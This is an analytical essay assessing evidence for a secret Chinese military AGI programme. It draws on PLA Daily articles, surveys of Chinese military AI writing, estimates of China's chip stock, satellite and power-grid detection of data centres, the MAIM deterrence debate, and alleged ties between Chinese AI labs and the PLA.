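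The translator does not describe a systematic search, but someone could do one. Lim has collected more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026, and searched them for terms about AI, command and Party control, but does not report a count for AGI. A yearly count of articles using "AGI", 通用人工智能 or 强人工智能 ("strong AI") would show whether Rong and Hu were alone.

There is also no sign of public orders to pursue AGI. At the Politburo session in July 2026, Xi called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for gradually creating an intelligent military system. Neither the English account nor Xinhua's Chinese text mentions AGI. Xi was setting out military priorities to the country's top leaders, so the omission is some evidence against AGI being an open goal of the PLA. It is very weak evidence about whether AGI is a secret goal, since Xinhua would have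 left that out.

The absence of later articles could mean that nobody was interested, that editors were ordered to drop the subject, or that officers took it up in internal journals. Going from one article to none is also a much smaller change than the one Flyorov noticed in fission research.

The article is slight evidence against a secret AGI programme at that date, because the commission would probably not have allowed discussion of surprise attacks with AGI in its own newspaper if it had already been treating AGI as a secret weapon. The evidence is only slight because armies often discuss a subject in general terms while keeping particular projects secret.

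### What the larger studies looked for

Surveys of many texts are a better guide to what officers usually write about than a single essay is. Three such surveys cover Chinese military AI, but none was designed to look for AGI, so they don't show that the PLA is uninterested in it.

For CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA authors wrote only 20 of the 59, defence-industry engineers and researchers wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Bresnick searched titles and abstracts for pairs of terms such as "weapon" and "artificial intelligence". An article on AGI weapons could have passed that filter, but Bresnick was recording technical problems, not long-term goals. The sample also ends a month after the release of ChatGPT, too early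 to show how officers reacted to it. Some authors call existing AI "weak", meaning that it suits only specific tasks with clear limits, which is the closest the sample comes to AGI.

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. They drew on 16 journals and on outlets such as PLA Daily. Most of the material was about using AI to find and strike targets faster, and a smaller share was about logistics. They did the work at RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence, so they would surely have recognised AGI as a subject, but they do not report searching for it.

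They did notice that PLA authors paid little attention to "uncontrolled AI agency" and the risk of escalation. They say they cannot tell whether PLA researchers lack interest, leave these subjects to civilians or write about them in closed journals. The sample may partly explain this. Rong and Hu discussed loss of control in PLA Daily during the period the study covers. The study's references don't include their article, but they do include an essay that ran in the same column two days later.

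Bresnick found much more concern about escalation than RAND did. Most authors cited in Bresnick's study thought that new military technologies could encourage pre-emptive strikes and arms races. The way each study chose its articles can explain much of the difference. Bresnick searched for "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which would turn up articles about how wars start. Many of RAND's 16 journals cover engineering subjects such as missiles and automatic control, and their authors have little reason to discuss the causes of war.

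The third survey, on nuclear deterrence, appeared in The New York Times on 23 November 2026. Its chief China correspondent, Chris Buckley, reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and spoke to experts and former American officials, according to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). Chinese researchers fear that AI could help American forces find and destroy China's missiles before China can use them. Two authors at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences wrote that AI could cut the time the United States needs for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

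Noude (2026), in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*, reports that other studies in the review look at how AI could help Chinese missiles get past enemy defences. Noude also notes that the review includes no official statement from Beijing. Neither Noude nor Stanciuc mentions AGI.

The review does suggest that many others share Rong and Hu's fear of a surprise attack that relies on AI. That fear gives the PLA a reason to want better AI, and perhaps AGI. But finding missiles faster does not require AGI, and China has more direct ways to protect its arsenal. It has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts, and in July 2026 it tested a long-range missile from a submarine.

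### Real weakness or a request for money?

Many writers in Bresnick's sample complain about the PLA's data. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy write that the military keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it. Others point out that China has not fought a war in over four decades, and that exercises are a poor substitute for combat. Researchers at a Tsinghua University laboratory describe Chinese military AI as "still in its infancy" compared with that of other military powers. Bresnick thinks this may be an overstatement.

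These complaints may be accurate, but they can also help the people who make them get funding. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor-industry alliance, for example, criticised the quality of Chinese sensors and then called for an industrial policy to fund companies that develop sensor materials. Bresnick sometimes treats a recommendation as evidence of a weakness, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. That is reasonable, but scholars everywhere recommend more research in their own field, so the method probably overcounts weaknesses.

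The shortage of good data is probably real. Authors at many institutions describe it, and Wang and colleagues found the same complaint in later publications. The commission itself warned against "fabricated training results" in disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025, according to Lim. The evidence that sensors are poor is weaker where it depends on someone whose industry would receive the money.

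Neither problem has much bearing on AGI. A lack of combat data would hold back a targeting system more than a general model, which learns mostly from ordinary text and computer code. Distrust of AI is more relevant. Many of the writers Bresnick studied worry that AI is hard to explain, predict or control, and officers who share that worry might not want to give AGI control of weapons. They could still want it for breaking codes or designing equipment.

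### Why officers insist that commanders decide

PLA Daily often publishes articles saying that a human commander must make the final decision. Lim counted 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of articles that mentioned AI or related technology rose from 967 to 2,513, so the share that called for human command grew only from about 4.7 to 6.1 percent. Most of the increase therefore comes from the newspaper's growing coverage of AI. Lim counted keywords and phrases and did not classify the articles by hand.

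Officers may sincerely believe what they write. They usually argue on professional grounds that only a person can bear responsibility for war. In Lim's collection, language about operations appears more than 20 times as often as language about Party control. But officers who write for a newspaper under the Political Work Department might say the same thing out of Party discipline, whatever they believed. Lim therefore treats the articles as evidence of the institution's commitment, not its sincerity.

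Officers also have their own positions to protect. By January 2026 Xi had removed five of the six members he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul suggest that China's leaders may want AI to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim notes that arguments for human command also defend professional officers against algorithms and politicians. PLA Daily was already publishing these arguments in 2018, so the recent purges cannot be their original cause.

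Even if Chinese officers sincerely believe that humans should stay in command, the PLA could still have a military AGI programme. It could build a system that matched its best strategists and require a general to approve every order.

The purges may matter more than the articles to the search for a secret programme. Lim suggests that Xi may now run military operations mainly through his personal staff, with the commission becoming ceremonial. If so, fewer senior officers would need to know about an AGI programme, making a leak less likely. The many vacant and temporary posts could also make a large programme harder to run.

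## What chips, electricity and data centres reveal

Hardware is the hardest part of a large AI project to hide. Even an AGI programme that very few people knew about would need somewhere to run. A large cluster of AI chips uses as much electricity as a town, gives off nearly all of it as heat and fills buildings that take a year or more to put up. Outsiders can use these requirements to work out roughly what to look for.

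### How much hardware a training run needs

The calculation uses one formula:

*training compute = number of chips × peak speed × fraction of that speed achieved × time*

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A chip's peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, but chips never reach it because they spend part of their time waiting for data. Analysts usually convert different chips into H100-equivalents, so a chip half as fast as Nvidia's H100 counts as half of one. The H100's peak is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision most frontier developers are thought to use.

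*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) applies the formula to a run of 10²⁷ operations, about twice Luong's estimate for Grok 4. The developer would need about 20,000 H100 chips running nonstop for two years at 40 percent of their peak speed. Each chip and its share of the server use about a kilowatt, and cooling adds roughly 60 percent. The total is 32 megawatts (MW), enough for 26,000 American homes. The chips would take up at least 4,000 square metres and the cooling equipment another 1,000.

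A two-year run makes sense in Parshall's scenario, where someone is cheating on a treaty that has slowed AI down. Without such a treaty, Parshall calculates, a run longer than about four and a half months isn't worth starting, because someone who starts later with better chips and methods will finish first. A government in a hurry might allow 100 days, which would require 146,000 H100s and about 37,000 square metres of space, the area of five football pitches.

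China would probably have to use its own chips for much of this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei's best training chip, the Ascend 950DT, has about half the performance of an H100. The 100-day run would need 290,000 of them, and Epoch expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 in 2026. Including other Ascend models, Huawei's total output for the year comes to 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. The run would use a sixth of that computing power.

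Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which it describes as roughly a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025. That implies China had about 2 million H100-equivalents in total. The table compares the frontier run with one a tenth the size.

| Operations | Time | H100-equivalents | Ascend 950DT chips | Power with H100s | Power with Ascend chips | Share of China's AI compute |
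|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 100 days | 146,000 | 290,000 | 230 MW | 370–430 MW | 7% |
| 10²⁷ | 2 years | 20,000 | 39,000 | 32 MW | 50–58 MW | 1% |
| 10²⁶ | 100 days | 15,000 | 29,000 | 23 MW | 37–43 MW | 0.7% |
| 10²⁶ | 2 years | 2,000 | 4,000 | 3 MW | 5–6 MW | 0.1% |

*All rows assume 40 percent of peak speed. The Ascend power figures scale up from two Chinese campuses that use older Ascend chips, plus 40 percent for cooling and losses. They describe capacity and the H100 figures describe average use, so the true gap is somewhat smaller.*

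Forty percent of peak may be too high for Huawei's chips, because the company's software is less mature than Nvidia's. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* questions whether the delivery company Meituan could have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, as it says it did. At 25 percent, the chip count in every row would be 60 percent higher. A real programme would also need chips for experiments and failed runs.

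A training run of 10²⁷ operations is no longer large by American standards. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI lists as the largest AI data centre by compute, has 1.1 million H100-equivalents and could finish the run in about two weeks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that, if trends held, the largest training run could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years. That is more than China's entire stock at the end of 2025, so China could not have built a project of that size, openly or in secret.

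The smaller project, a run of 10²⁶ operations, would still take nearly seven times as many operations as Luong estimates for Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's leading model of 2025. But an institute willing to spend two years on it could do it with 2,000 H100s and 3 MW of power, in part of one ordinary building.

### Counting the chips

One way to look for a hidden cluster is to add up all the chips China has made or imported, subtract those whose owners are known and see how many are left. Even the total is hard to estimate. Huawei doesn't publish its output, so Epoch estimated it from the supply of memory, the component that limits production. Epoch counted the memory that Chinese factories could make, that Huawei had stockpiled from abroad and that smugglers probably brought in.

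Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute vary with the method. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which summarises Epoch's work with customs records, says about 10 percent of the compute added since 2022 ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives a figure of roughly 15 percent, citing Epoch.

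Chinese official figures offer a rough check on Epoch's estimate. Tao reports a national total of 788 exaflops (1 exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second) in June 2025, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s at the numerical precision Tao gives. By May 2026 Inner Mongolia alone had 277 exaflops, about 17 percent of the national total, according to Trivium China (2026). This implies around 1.6 million H100-equivalents nationwide, if the officials were still counting the same way. Epoch used a quite different method and reached a total of the same order, so neither Epoch nor the officials are likely to be wrong by a factor of ten. But the frontier run needs only 7 percent of the total, and nobody knows whether the official figures include military machines.

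Smuggling is the largest source of error. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it in two ways. On the export side, Epoch started with indictments and press investigations covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of black-market dealers by the volume each one handles. The combined 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a spread nine times what the frontier run needs.

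Most of that uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling is detected, for which Epoch allowed a range of 10 to 80 percent. Trade records confirm that a lot gets through. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that traces illicit networks, found diverted chips in government records covering only six months and says its count almost certainly understates the total.

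A military programme might not need smugglers, since it could get chips directly from Huawei. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, expects Chinese products to supply nearly 90 percent of the country's high-end AI chip market this year. As that share grows, foreign customs records will cover a smaller proportion of the chips China has.

Subtracting the chips of known owners from the total is harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) tried it with Epoch's worldwide data in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how governments could enforce AI agreements. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a particular company. It listed another 1.12 million under "China", with no breakdown by customer. So an analyst can't yet subtract the chips of Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to see whether 146,000 are missing. Even a full list of owners wouldn't show who uses the chips, because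 most frontier developers don't own the chips they train on, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes.

### Satellite and thermal images

An analyst can look for data centres instead of counting chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment on the roof or beside the walls, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. Epoch counts the cooling units and measures their fans to estimate how much heat they can remove, and uses that to estimate how much power the servers use. It then infers the number of chips from the power estimate and the types of chip the owner probably had at the time.

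Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows how well open sources can track a data centre in China. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, bulldozers began clearing the land in October 2023 after an official ceremony. By June 2025 satellite images showed coloured streaks on some of the first building's cooling fans, a sign that the blades were turning. In March 2026 there was water vapour above them. In May cars stood outside a second building, whose fans had also started, and a third building was running in August. Epoch estimates that the site has 170 MW of server power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7 percent of Colossus 2.

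The power estimates are fairly accurate. Based on additional analysis, Epoch estimates that four in five are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment can still cause large errors. Epoch first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the building. Some Amazon data centres that can hold tens of thousands of chips have no visible fans.

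Whether a data centre can be detected depends more on its size than on the method used to look for it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. At that size the operator normally installs cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, which are unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. At about 1 MW the cooling looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and at about 100 kW the whole cluster fits in a 12-metre container.

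The 10 MW threshold is based on one study by Joshua Clymer, whose image-recognition program identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Sorting images of known buildings is also much easier than searching a country the size of China. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can fully rule out clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner deliberately hides the site, though they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

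By that standard, the 100-day frontier run would be hard to hide on one site. The smaller run would also be detectable if it were completed in 100 days, but observers would probably take the site for another commercial data centre. If the smaller run were spread over two years, it would fall below the threshold.

Thermal images can show whether a site is running. Lagonsin (2026), in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, describes an image with a resolution of 3.5 metres that showed hot cooling systems and transformers at a bitcoin mine. An AI cluster would look much the same. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), also doubt that ordinary satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from others. They suggest that geophysical sensors, which states already use to detect underground construction, could help detect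 buried sites.

Analysts sometimes fill this gap with speculation. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, an online essay, proposes that a huge military complex under construction near the capital hides an AGI data centre. Its author admits that a preliminary, non-specialist check found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that the Party would naturally conceal it, which makes the theory almost impossible to disprove. A better test is to look for cooling equipment and power lines, since a frontier cluster under the complex would have to shed some 400 MW of heat.

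### How much of China the data cover

Epoch estimates that its data-centre database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. It gives no separate figure for China, and most entries in the database are American. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch's data on computing clusters up to July 2025. They treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because coverage was limited and China's computing infrastructure is generally opaque.

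The second Chinese campus in the table's power estimate is at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates its capacity at 123,000 H100-equivalents. In May 2026 this site and Horinger together had about 164,000, nearly three-fifths of what Trivium's figure implies for the whole province. Outsiders can therefore trace a good part of the official total for one of China's main computing regions to particular buildings. But China has many other regions, and *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that the country already had 633 large data centres of all kinds in 2023.

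Epoch finds sites largely through company announcements, news reports and social media, then checks them with satellites. Both Inner Mongolian campuses began with a public ceremony. A secret site would not have one, so its chance of being in the database is well below 46 percent.

### Electricity and construction records

An electricity company can find much smaller clusters than a satellite can. Parshall studied sites of just 16 chips, which draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses use less power at night, but a training cluster runs around the clock, so it stands out in the meter readings. Utilities can also detect stolen power by comparing what they send down a line with the total on the customers' meters. British Columbia's utility did this in the 2010s to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity at up to 4,000 sites, each using about as much power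 as a 16-chip cluster. It cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

Detecting secret AI training from electricity use requires trustworthy grid data. China's grid companies are state-owned, so Beijing could use this method to find a private company training a model in secret, but foreigners can't use it to find training that the Chinese government wants to hide.

An owner can also hide a cluster's power use by running it off the electricity connection of a much larger user. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the cluster for the extra load to go unnoticed. In the United States, about fifty industrial sites, such as refineries and steel mills, are large enough to hide the 32 MW cluster, and about half of them generate their own power. China makes more than half of the world's steel and aluminium, so it presumably has many more such sites, a lot of them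 state-owned.

The owner could also split the training among many small sites that exchange results from time to time. Parshall calculates that a run of 10²⁶ operations over two years would take about 130 sites of 16 chips each. Every site brings in electricians, internet providers and building staff who might notice something, and the chips need regular repairs. American inspectors who visited about 2,650 possible hosts a year at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site. Nobody can send inspectors to Chinese factories, but a Chinese programme would also have the problem of keeping so many people quiet.

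Construction records help mostly with timing. In September 2026 a local government announced that Huawei had filed completion papers for another Horinger building, and Epoch used the notice to predict when the servers would start. Baker and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that data centres also need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' statements and documents could reveal a hidden site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements with images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis and found that official timelines and permits were not reliable on their own.

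### The supercomputers missing from the Top500

China has already kept very large computers off the public record. The Top500 ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year, but includes only those whose owners run a standard test and send in the result. Chinese machines held first place from 2013 to 2017, but their successors never appeared on the list.

In October 2021 The Next Platform, a trade publication, reported that China already had two exascale computers (machines that can do at least 10¹⁸ calculations a second), OceanLight and Tianhe-3. OceanLight, a Sunway machine in Wuxi, had reportedly passed that mark in March while using about 35 MW. David Kahaner of the Asian Technology Information Program described both computers that November at the main American supercomputing conference, where a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, the field's best-known award, for a simulation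 on the new Sunway machine. The first exascale computer on the official list was the American Frontier, in May 2022.

Specialists usually attribute the silence to fear of sanctions. Washington had put seven Chinese supercomputing organisations on its trade blacklist in April 2021, and announcing a record would have drawn attention to their chip suppliers. The supercomputers have close ties to the military. NUDT designed the Tianhe machines, and American officials link the Sunway line to the Jiangnan Institute, the PLA body that later had trouble buying Nvidia chips.

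An analyst who relied on the Top500 in mid-2021 would have concluded that China had no exascale computer, although it had two. The secret lasted only months because scientists who used one of the machines published their work to get credit for it. A programme that forbade its staff to publish could have kept the secret longer.

The machines were less useful for AI than their speed suggests. In 2022 a team that included Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, and researchers from Tsinghua University and other institutions published BaGuaLu, a system for training language models on the whole Sunway computer. They said it could handle a model with 174 trillion parameters, which they compared to the number of synapses in a human brain. While training a smaller model, it ran at slightly over 10¹⁸ operations a second, which about 1,300 H100s could match on the assumptions used above. At that rate a run of 10²⁷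 operations would take some thirty years, though better software might shorten it. China's undisclosed supercomputers therefore show that it can hide a 35 MW machine for a while, but not that it had the means to train a frontier model in secret.

### What a building can't show

The campus at Ulanqab has enough chips to complete the 10²⁷ run in about 120 days. VNET, which runs the site, says it handles training for large language models. Epoch thinks ByteDance may own and use the chips, but marks both guesses as speculative. Satellite images would look the same if the PLA rented the whole campus for four months.

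The main limit of all the evidence in this section is that it measures capacity, and a military programme could use capacity that someone else had built for ordinary reasons. PLA units already rent commercial computing for smaller jobs. Customers often share one building, with the same electricity and cooling, an arrangement that Lawfare says accounts for more than 90 percent of public data centres worldwide. Detailed readings from a site's electricity meter can show whether it is training a model or running one, but not whether the model is military or civilian. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its compute unless chip sellers and cloud companies have to check who their customers are.

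A data centre's location is also weak evidence of its purpose. National policy has encouraged huge computing sites in remote parts of western China since 2021, so a site there is not suspicious in itself. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) describes a plan to place computing hubs in provinces such as Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, where clean energy is plentiful.

Training a model to a given level of ability also takes less compute each year, which makes it easier to hide. Parshall uses a figure of threefold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency, so the same result takes a third of the compute a year later. After two years, the frontier run in the table would need about a ninth of its original compute, roughly as much as the smaller project. The leading American models will have improved by then, but a government that cared more about reaching a particular ability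 than about being first could wait until the project was small enough to hide.

### The argument over deterrence

These limits matter for a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The three expect the United States and China to deter each other from a bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it, with cyberattacks or even missiles. To do that, each country has to know how far the other has got.

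AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that neither side would know well enough how far the other had got. Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because a new algorithm can matter more, and a breakthrough might come faster than spies could report it. Work spread over many laboratories is hard to follow. Spying could also make matters worse, since a state that steals secrets to monitor its rival can use them to catch up. In the article's hypothetical example, American officials see China stockpiling chips, conclude that it is surging ahead and attack, when it is only preparing a national cloud service.

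"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, anticipated part of this. It says states would need ways to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only serve consumers. It predicts that espionage would supply much of this information, so its plan does not depend on satellites alone. It also suggests that AI tools could help with verification once development needs less compute or becomes less centralised. The article replies that such tools don't exist yet and might arrive too late.

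The hardware research supports the MAIM paper's position on very large projects. A run that uses a million or more H100-equivalents can't be hidden in China today, and splitting it up would require far more people to keep the secret. The article's main example, the surprise over DeepSeek's R1 model, is also weaker than it looks, because DeepSeek published R1 itself. American officials were surprised because they had underestimated what the company could do with its chips, not because they had overlooked a hidden data centre.

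The critics are right that tracking hardware can miss smaller projects and that it can't establish the purpose of a project of any size. A government watching China's hardware would be most likely to miss a programme with a few thousand chips. With a campus as large as Ulanqab, it would be more likely to mistake a commercial project for a military one than to miss the project.

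## Companies and researchers who could serve a military programme

The PLA could later take over a commercial project, so an observer who mistook it for a military one might be wrong only about the timing. Several Chinese laboratories openly aim to build AGI. If one succeeds, the state could buy the model, copy it or order the company to hand it over. A separate military programme would have to compete with these companies for engineers and chips, and might well finish after them.

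The American military already gets its most capable models from private companies, so it does not need an AGI project of its own to obtain them. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

Waiting for a company to build AGI has drawbacks for the PLA. The PLA gets little say in what the company builds, and if the company publishes the weights, American forces can have the model on the same day. Seizing a laboratory could also drive away its foreign customers and some of its scientists. A government that wanted AGI mainly as a weapon might therefore prefer its own programme, or might intervene in a laboratory before the decisive model came out.

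### What the laboratories say they are building

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told prospective investors in 2026 that AGI was a primary goal and that research would come before revenue, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances*. Liang also promised at least one group of investors that DeepSeek would keep releasing open models, according to Fan and Li's (2026) Bloomberg report, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*.

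In July a transcript of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors spread online. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* translates selected answers, in which Liang says that each DeepSeek model should first of all help the company build the next one faster. He calls this "the fastest route to AGI", but adds that AI cannot yet do this work without people. Liang has not confirmed the transcript and Bloomberg has not verified it. But Fan and Li report that he suspended a second funding round partly out of frustration at the online reports, which suggests that at least some of the transcript is genuine.

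Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu (which calls itself Z.ai abroad), has described a similar loop that runs through the physical world. In remarks quoted by ChinaTalk, he proposes to build a "brain", give it hands and feet, and retrain it on the results of its actions. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu), told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself.

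All three men had a commercial interest in what they said. Liang was raising money, Zhang spoke shortly before Zhipu's stock-market listing, and Wu was addressing customers. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also names Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry where companies talk less about AGI than their American rivals do and compete on efficiency and adoption instead.

However, a company can work on self-improving AI without talking about AGI. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, announced in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in September 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. ChinaTalk notes that neither used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement. Any software company would want AI to write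 its code, so this work is weak evidence that a developer is pursuing AGI. But a military that took over such a laboratory would gain its capabilities, whatever the founders intended.

### Downloading a model

The simplest way for the PLA to obtain a laboratory's work is to download an open-weight model, which is a set of files. DeepSeek's R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters and takes up roughly 700 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A military unit could get the files from a public website or a contractor, move them to a network with no internet connection, and train the model further on its own data.

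A military unit could run DeepSeek's models on its own machines without the company knowing. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, DeepSeek has released all its models since R1 under the MIT licence and earns nothing when an organisation runs them on its own machines. The licence lets anyone use and alter the models without asking permission. The unit would need no contract or invoice, and its queries would never reach DeepSeek's servers. Outsiders would see evidence of this use only if the unit advertised for servers or installation help, or if its researchers published a paper.

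In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, had built a military chatbot on Llama, a model from the American company Meta. Outsiders learned of the chatbot because the researchers wrote a paper about it. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and Meta said it had not authorised the work.

A military unit that downloads a model doesn't get the training data, the failed experiments or the people who know how to build the next version. It would therefore get AGI this way only if a company built AGI and then gave it away, which Liang seems to intend.

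Beijing may stop Chinese companies from publishing the weights of their best models. In October 2026 it proposed limits on exports of certain advanced AI models, according to *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan Ho-Him, 2026). If the rules did this, the PLA would need a company's help to get the weights, which would create records and witnesses. The rules could also have an ordinary economic purpose, since Washington restricts exports of advanced chips.

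### Contracts, staff, law and the Party

Among the other routes, contracts through intermediaries have the strongest evidence. For example, private firms sell to the PLA tools based on DeepSeek's models, though they don't need DeepSeek's agreement to do so.

Shared staff would be a more direct link. For example, a professor could advise a laboratory while working on a defence project, or a company could lend engineers to a military institute. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University, which also does defence research, so such contact would be easy to arrange. The published American allegations against DeepSeek and Alibaba do not name anyone who works for either company and also for the PLA.

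Chinese law gives the state a strong claim on companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property once the legislature has decided to mobilise. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House Select Committee on China, appealed to this kind of legal power when he wrote in a November 2025 press release that Alibaba "has no choice" but to give the Party sensitive customer data (*Moolenaar*, 2025).

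Moolenaar is probably right that a Chinese company could not refuse the state if it insisted. But the same laws apply to companies of every kind, so they aren't evidence of which ones the state has approached. A duty to hand over data or equipment is also different from a duty to spend years building a military system. The mobilisation law would be hard to use in secret, although officials could pressure a company without invoking any law.

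Party organisations are just as common. Party rules call for a branch wherever three or more full members work, and company law requires firms to accommodate its activities. A branch gives the Party a channel into a laboratory, but most large Chinese companies have a branch, as do many foreign companies in China. Minutes that recorded a branch passing on military instructions would be good evidence of a military link.

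The state can also buy influence. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, one of Beijing's main AI funds, invested in DeepSeek's first funding round, which raised $7 billion. The fund's stake may give it information about the company's plans. The stake is weaker evidence that the state controls DeepSeek, because commercial investors such as Tencent also took part and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly supplied 40 percent of the money himself. Liang apparently told investors that the government "won't give me a single cent". ChinaTalk advises against taking this literally, given how much power the Party has over a small laboratory.

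### What American officials have alleged

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its trade blacklist and accused it of advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. The department's notice included a short reason but no supporting documents. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee published its annex on Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force.

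In June 2025, a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to Chinese military and intelligence operations, the most direct accusation against the company (published in NDTV as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*). The official said this support went beyond open access to DeepSeek's models.

The official said DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and related organisations, a figure Reuters could not verify. Even if the figure is correct, those records could all come from contractors who used DeepSeek's free model weights. The official also said DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. That would show real cooperation, but the official named no institution or contract. DeepSeek and the Chinese ministries did not respond to Reuters'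 questions.

The same official said that DeepSeek had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia, but would not say whether it had succeeded. Nvidia replied that its review pointed to lawfully acquired H800 chips. According to ChinaTalk, Liang says in the leaked minutes that DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips", which gives the official's claim some support. Even if DeepSeek broke American export rules, that would not show it was working for the PLA, because it would want the chips for its own models anyway.

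In November 2025, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of giving technical support to Chinese military operations against American targets. The memo gave no details of the targets, according to Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025). It also alleged that Alibaba gave the PLA customer data and "AI-related services", as quoted in Trivium China's *White House memo accuses Alibaba of supporting the PLA* (2025). The Financial Times could not verify the claims, and Alibaba called the report "completely false", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US*. The Chinese embassy in Washington also rejected the accusation.

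### The Pentagon's list

Congress requires the Pentagon to publish a list of "Chinese military companies" every year. The June 2026 edition added Alibaba and Baidu. Being listed damages a company's reputation, and since 30 June the Pentagon has generally been barred from contracting directly with listed companies. Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) expects the ban to have little immediate effect, given the kind of companies on the list.

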